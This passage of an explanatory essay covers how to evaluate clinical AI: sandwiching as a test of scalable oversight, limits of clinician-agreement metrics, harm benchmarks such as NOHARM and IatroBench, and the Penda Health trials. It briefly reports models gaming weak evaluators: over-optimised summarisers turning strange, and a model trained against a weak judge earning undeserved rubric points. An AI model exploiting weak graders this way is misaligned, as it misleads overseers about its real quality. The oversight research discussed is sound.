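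Cotra proposed testing solutions on problems where someone knows the answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes the design, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In a medical version, laypeople would try to train a model to give good health advice without any help from doctors, including anything the doctors had written. Doctors would judge the results only at the end. If a method let laypeople produce a model that doctors approved of, it might also let doctors train a model that knew more than they did.

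The laypeople would need more than their own opinions, so they might use other models to explain medical terms and find relevant papers, split a hard question into parts that different people could check, or have the model justify its advice in simpler language. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts was a partial precedent. Models trained on people's ratings wrote better summaries than the people who wrote the posts, but the raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. When the researchers optimised the model too strongly for high predicted ratings, its summaries became repetitive and strange.

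One objection is that a model may have learned many things people say about an illness, some right and some wrong, without learning which are right. Better questions or rewards would then fail to draw out the truth, and the trainers would have to supply it themselves. Alternatively, the model may represent the facts fairly well and add errors when it imitates someone who would make them.

The fine-tuning experiments give some support to the second view. Epifano's models differed by more than 50 points in the quality of their medical advice, yet all scored within one point of the original model on medical exam questions, so those trained on bad advice could evidently still pick the right answers. Similarly, about 140 examples of good health advice can't have taught GPT-4o how to behave from scratch, so they probably restored something it had already learned. But people already know this medicine,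 and the models had seen it stated correctly many times, so the experiments don't show that a model has worked out anything that doctors haven't.

Another objection is that trainers who can't judge an answer will reward whatever looks good to them. Business owners face this problem when they hire a lawyer to write a contract. They know what they want but can't tell whether the contract achieves it, and centuries of practice haven't produced a reliable solution. The same problem appeared in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment, where a model trained with a weak judge gained many points that stronger judges considered undeserved. More time or more helpers might partly make up for laypeople's lack of expertise, but only an experiment can show how much.

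Sandwiching also depends on doctors being right. If the doctors who judge the final model prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis, they will mark down a model that correctly advises against the drugs, and the researchers will reject a method that worked. The researchers would do better to choose questions that trials have already settled and give the doctors those results before they judge.

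## Testing whether a trained system practises soundly

To test a system that imitates clinicians, researchers usually count how often it agrees with them. This is easy because the health record already contains each clinician's decision, but agreement doesn't show whether the decision was sound.

### What 90% agreement means

Suppose that each case has two options, one of them sound, and clinicians choose the sound one in 75% of cases. A system agrees with them in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, either the system or the clinician is right. If it is always the system, the system is sound in 85% of cases. If it is always the clinician, the system is sound in only 65%. In general,

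system's soundness = clinicians' soundness + x − y

where x is the share of cases in which the system departs from an unsound decision, and y is the share in which it departs from a sound one. Agreement reveals only their sum, which is 10% here.

A system that was sound in every case would agree with these clinicians only 75% of the time. It would rank below the first system on agreement, even if the first system was sound in just 65% of cases. Off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared under the system's decisions, doesn't depend on agreement in this way, but confounding can bias its estimates.

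### Blind review of disagreements

Whether the system is better than the clinicians depends only on the cases where they disagree, so experts can start with those. The experts should see both plans in the same format, without knowing which came from the system. Suppose the system and the clinicians disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the experts correctly favour the system in 60 of those. Then x is 6% and y is 4%, so the system is sound in 77% of cases.

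However, this review misses every error that the system shares with clinicians. The clinicians made 250 unsound decisions and the system corrected 60, so the other 190 are among the 900 cases where both agree. If the experts also reviewed a random 100 of those cases, they would find about 21 unsound decisions. Developers who train a system to imitate clinicians particularly need this extra sample, because imitation leads the system to share clinicians' errors.

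Some researchers have measured whether a system agrees with clinicians separately from whether its suggestions are appropriate. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* compared a recommender's top four suggestions with the tests that children received at their first hormone clinic visit, then surveyed specialists on whether its suggestions were appropriate.

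In the 2020 trial of the order recommender OrderRex, Kumar and colleagues had 43 physicians each treat five simulated patients with conditions such as meningitis or a blood clot in the lungs. The physicians saw OrderRex's suggestions for three of the five patients, chosen at random. A panel of four physicians scored how appropriate each order was for that stage of the case, from −10 (very inappropriate) to 10 (very appropriate).

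With OrderRex, the average score per order was 0.11 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and physicians placed 9% more orders. The trial was poorly suited to detecting overuse, since one of the five cases had no orders with a negative score and another had only one. Kumar and colleagues warn that a recommender may lead physicians to follow "common, but not necessarily good" practices.

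### Harmful actions and harmful omissions

Overuse and underuse need opposite corrections, so a test should count them separately. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models' advice. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on written questions that primary care physicians at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case the researchers listed actions a physician might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action on a version of the RAND/UCLA scale.

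Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 counts as a harmful action. The possible harm counts as severe only if all three raters judge it severe. NOHARM therefore measures appropriateness, and its harm rates are not rates of injury to real patients.

The 2026 results focus on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

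Some of these omissions may not matter much in practice. The language model that grades the advice often marks an action as missing if the advice only implies it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told.

NOHARM's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a good plan needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm and four whose omission could cause mild harm. A plan that includes only the severe-harm action covers 24/28, or 86%, of the weighted total, while a plan with only the other four covers 14%. Without weights, the figures would be 20% and 80%. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable model rankings, so the weights don't mean a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

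PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that, on the benchmark's first version, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and GPT-5 made 14.5. Those figures count errors, while the newer ones count cases with a possible severe harm, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved. Doximity, which sells a clinical AI tool, says the tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM.

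*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the two kinds of harm separately. The table shows the average scores for four of its six models. Higher scores mean more harm.

| Model | Harmful omissions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

A test that counted only harmful actions would rank GPT-5.2 as the safest of the four, although GPT-5.2 left out more than Opus or Mistral Large did. Opus also did the scoring, so other judges need to confirm its good result.

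Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models instead. But if the models learned the same mistaken practice from similar text, they could all approve it.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

A system can do well on average and still respond to facts that have nothing to do with a patient's needs. To detect this, researchers can write two versions of a case that differ in one such fact. For example, they might change a bronchitis patient's address from Staten Island to Manhattan and see whether the system still recommends an antibiotic.

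Language models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers also need to repeat cases unchanged. If a system changes its recommendation in 8% of exact repeats and in 14% of pairs that differ in one fact, only the extra 6 percentage points suggest that the fact affects the recommendation.

NOHARM includes 1,000 altered cases. A language model drafted 20 changes to each original case, such as adding to the patient's medical history, and specialists selected ten that should not change the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though scores fell less for the clinical search tools than for general models.

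Consistent advice can still be bad, since a system that gives every bronchitis patient an antibiotic will pass any number of these tests.

### Cases where common practice is wrong

Blind review is less useful when the reviewers make the same mistake as the clinicians. Researchers can instead test the system on decisions where trials have shown common practice to be wrong. A system that only copies the majority will fail on these cases.

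The test also needs similar-looking cases in which the usual treatment is right. Suppose it has 50 patients with bronchitis who don't need an antibiotic and 50 with bacterial pneumonia who do. A system that always prescribes and one that never prescribes would each get half the cases right. Only a system that can tell the two illnesses apart will do much better.

The answer key can be wrong. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a small project's benchmark of decisions based on patients' intake information, reports that its old labels disagreed with its reference on 37 of 142 cases. Cortico replaced the labels with rules that each cite a source, then had reviewers check the rules blind on 250 new cases. The rules failed three of the criteria Cortico had set in advance, mostly because of one group of cases. After Cortico set that group aside, the rules passed five of six criteria on another 250 cases.

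MedSafe-Dx also has some of the most recent scores for current models. On 900 new cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8. The differences between these four are too small to say which is best. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored −116.6, which is worse than the score for a policy of escalating every patient.

These scores measure appropriateness as Cortico's rules define it. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 helped code those rules, and that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the literature reference. Three of the four leading models therefore helped create the test, which may have favoured them.

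### Physicians with and without AI advice

Good advice helps patients only if clinicians use it well. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer five simulated cases with or without GPT-4. NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did better.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2026 with 101 physicians and the NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI modestly improved their scores, but they still scored lower than leading models did alone. The physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. The researchers calculated that adding all its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved.

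Both trials measured how appropriate the written answers were. A physician can add another test to a written plan without consequence, but a real patient has to undergo the test and deal with any false alarm.

### Two studies in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested AI advice with real patients. Its system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. As a clinician fills in the record, AI Consult checks each step and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

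Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had randomly given access to the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

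These ratings measured appropriateness only as far as the notes showed it. The largest improvement, a 32% reduction in errors, was in taking and recording the patient's history. AI Consult prompts for missing details, so some care may have looked better because the notes were fuller. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

GPT-4.1 also rated the visits. Its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1's ratings may have been biased towards AI Consult because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the two models may rate care similarly. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

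To measure patient benefit, Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no outcome data.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested more directly whether patients benefited. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

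The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw clinicians with AI Consult and 24 saw clinicians without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that patients benefited.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. Better decisions may have had little effect on the failure rate because about 98% of patients did well anyway. To reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a simple trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had.

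Experts rated care as better overall with AI Consult, but the trial found no clear effect on a common error, prescribing unnecessary antibiotics for fever. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got an antibiotic in the AI group and 79% in the other group. Neither this difference nor the difference in correct antibiotic use was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be deeply ingrained, or that the trial had too few such patients to detect a change.

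Both studies tested a general language model given written instructions, not a system trained on clinicians' records, so they show how AI advice can affect care but not whether a system can learn sound practice by imitation. OrderRex learned by imitation, but Kumar and colleagues tested it only on simulated patients.

Other studies of language models in hospitals are at an earlier stage. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED in an emergency department. The department introduced the system safely, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. A planned study, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, would test advice from ChatGPT-5 with 1,000 participants, but it had not begun recruiting in May 2026.

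### When a system learns from its own advice

Once clinicians use a system, its advice affects their decisions, which then enter the health record. If developers train the next version on that record, it learns partly from the previous version's advice.

Suppose clinicians left to themselves prescribe an antibiotic in 70% of bronchitis visits, so a system that recommends the most common choice always recommends one. If clinicians follow the system in half of visits and otherwise decide as before, the recorded rate of prescribing becomes

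0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

The next version learns from this that 85% of clinicians' decisions favour the antibiotic. The system's agreement with clinicians also rises from 70% to 85%, although its advice hasn't changed.

This loop can also preserve outdated practice. Suppose a new trial persuades clinicians to prescribe the antibiotic in only 20% of the visits where they decide for themselves. If they follow the system in half of all visits, the recorded rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the next version still recommends the antibiotic. If they follow it in only 30% of visits, the rate is 0.44 and the next version stops recommending it. Clinicians who had read the trial would probably follow the system less often, but those who hadn't might keep relying on it.

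Kumar and colleagues designed OrderRex to keep learning from new records. In their trial, physicians used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where they had them, so in a real hospital, many of the orders in later training data would have come from OrderRex's suggestions. They didn't test this feedback loop, because they froze OrderRex for the trial.

AI Consult also affected what clinicians did before they saw its advice. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record got a red signal when AI Consult first checked it fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. If the advice had been wrong, clinicians might have learned its errors in the same way.

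### Keeping a record of independent decisions

Developers can mark which decisions the system influenced and leave them out of training, but they can't identify those decisions just by checking whether the clinician and the system agree. In the bronchitis example, clinicians prescribe an antibiotic in 70 of 100 visits. If the system always recommends one, its advice matches all 70 prescriptions, even if no clinician looked at it. If developers removed those 70 visits, only the 30 without a prescription would remain, and the next version would learn never to prescribe.

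A better method is to have clinicians enter a provisional decision before they see the advice. Even that decision won't be fully independent if earlier advice has changed their habits, as it seems to have done at Penda.

Developers can also withhold the system from some clinicians or sites. In the 2025 study, AI Consult ran in the background for the comparison group and logged its advice without showing it to anyone, so Penda had a record of both the advice and the decisions clinicians made without it. But clinicians at the same site can influence one another. In the 2026 trial, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Comparing whole sites would reduce this mixing, though patients might differ between sites.

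Logging clinicians' reasons for overriding advice would help developers decide what to learn from each override. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232.

The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians fully followed the alert in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the 805 departures from its advice were unjustified. A developer who treated every override as a correction would therefore train the system on many mistakes. But some overrides were sound, and a clinician may have had a good reason that the experts couldn't see in the notes.

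Unless clinicians record why they didn't follow an alert, it is also unclear whether they disagreed with it or just didn't read it. Penda coached clinicians to act on red alerts and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. This may have prevented errors, but it makes following an alert weaker evidence that the clinician thought the advice was right.

Finally, developers can test each new version on a fixed set of expert-rated cases that never enter its training data. If a new version agrees more with recent records but does no better on these cases, it may be learning from its own advice. The cases have to stay private. Wu and colleagues gave one model the public NOHARM cases and their answers to consult, and trained another on the same material. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but clearly worse on the private ones.
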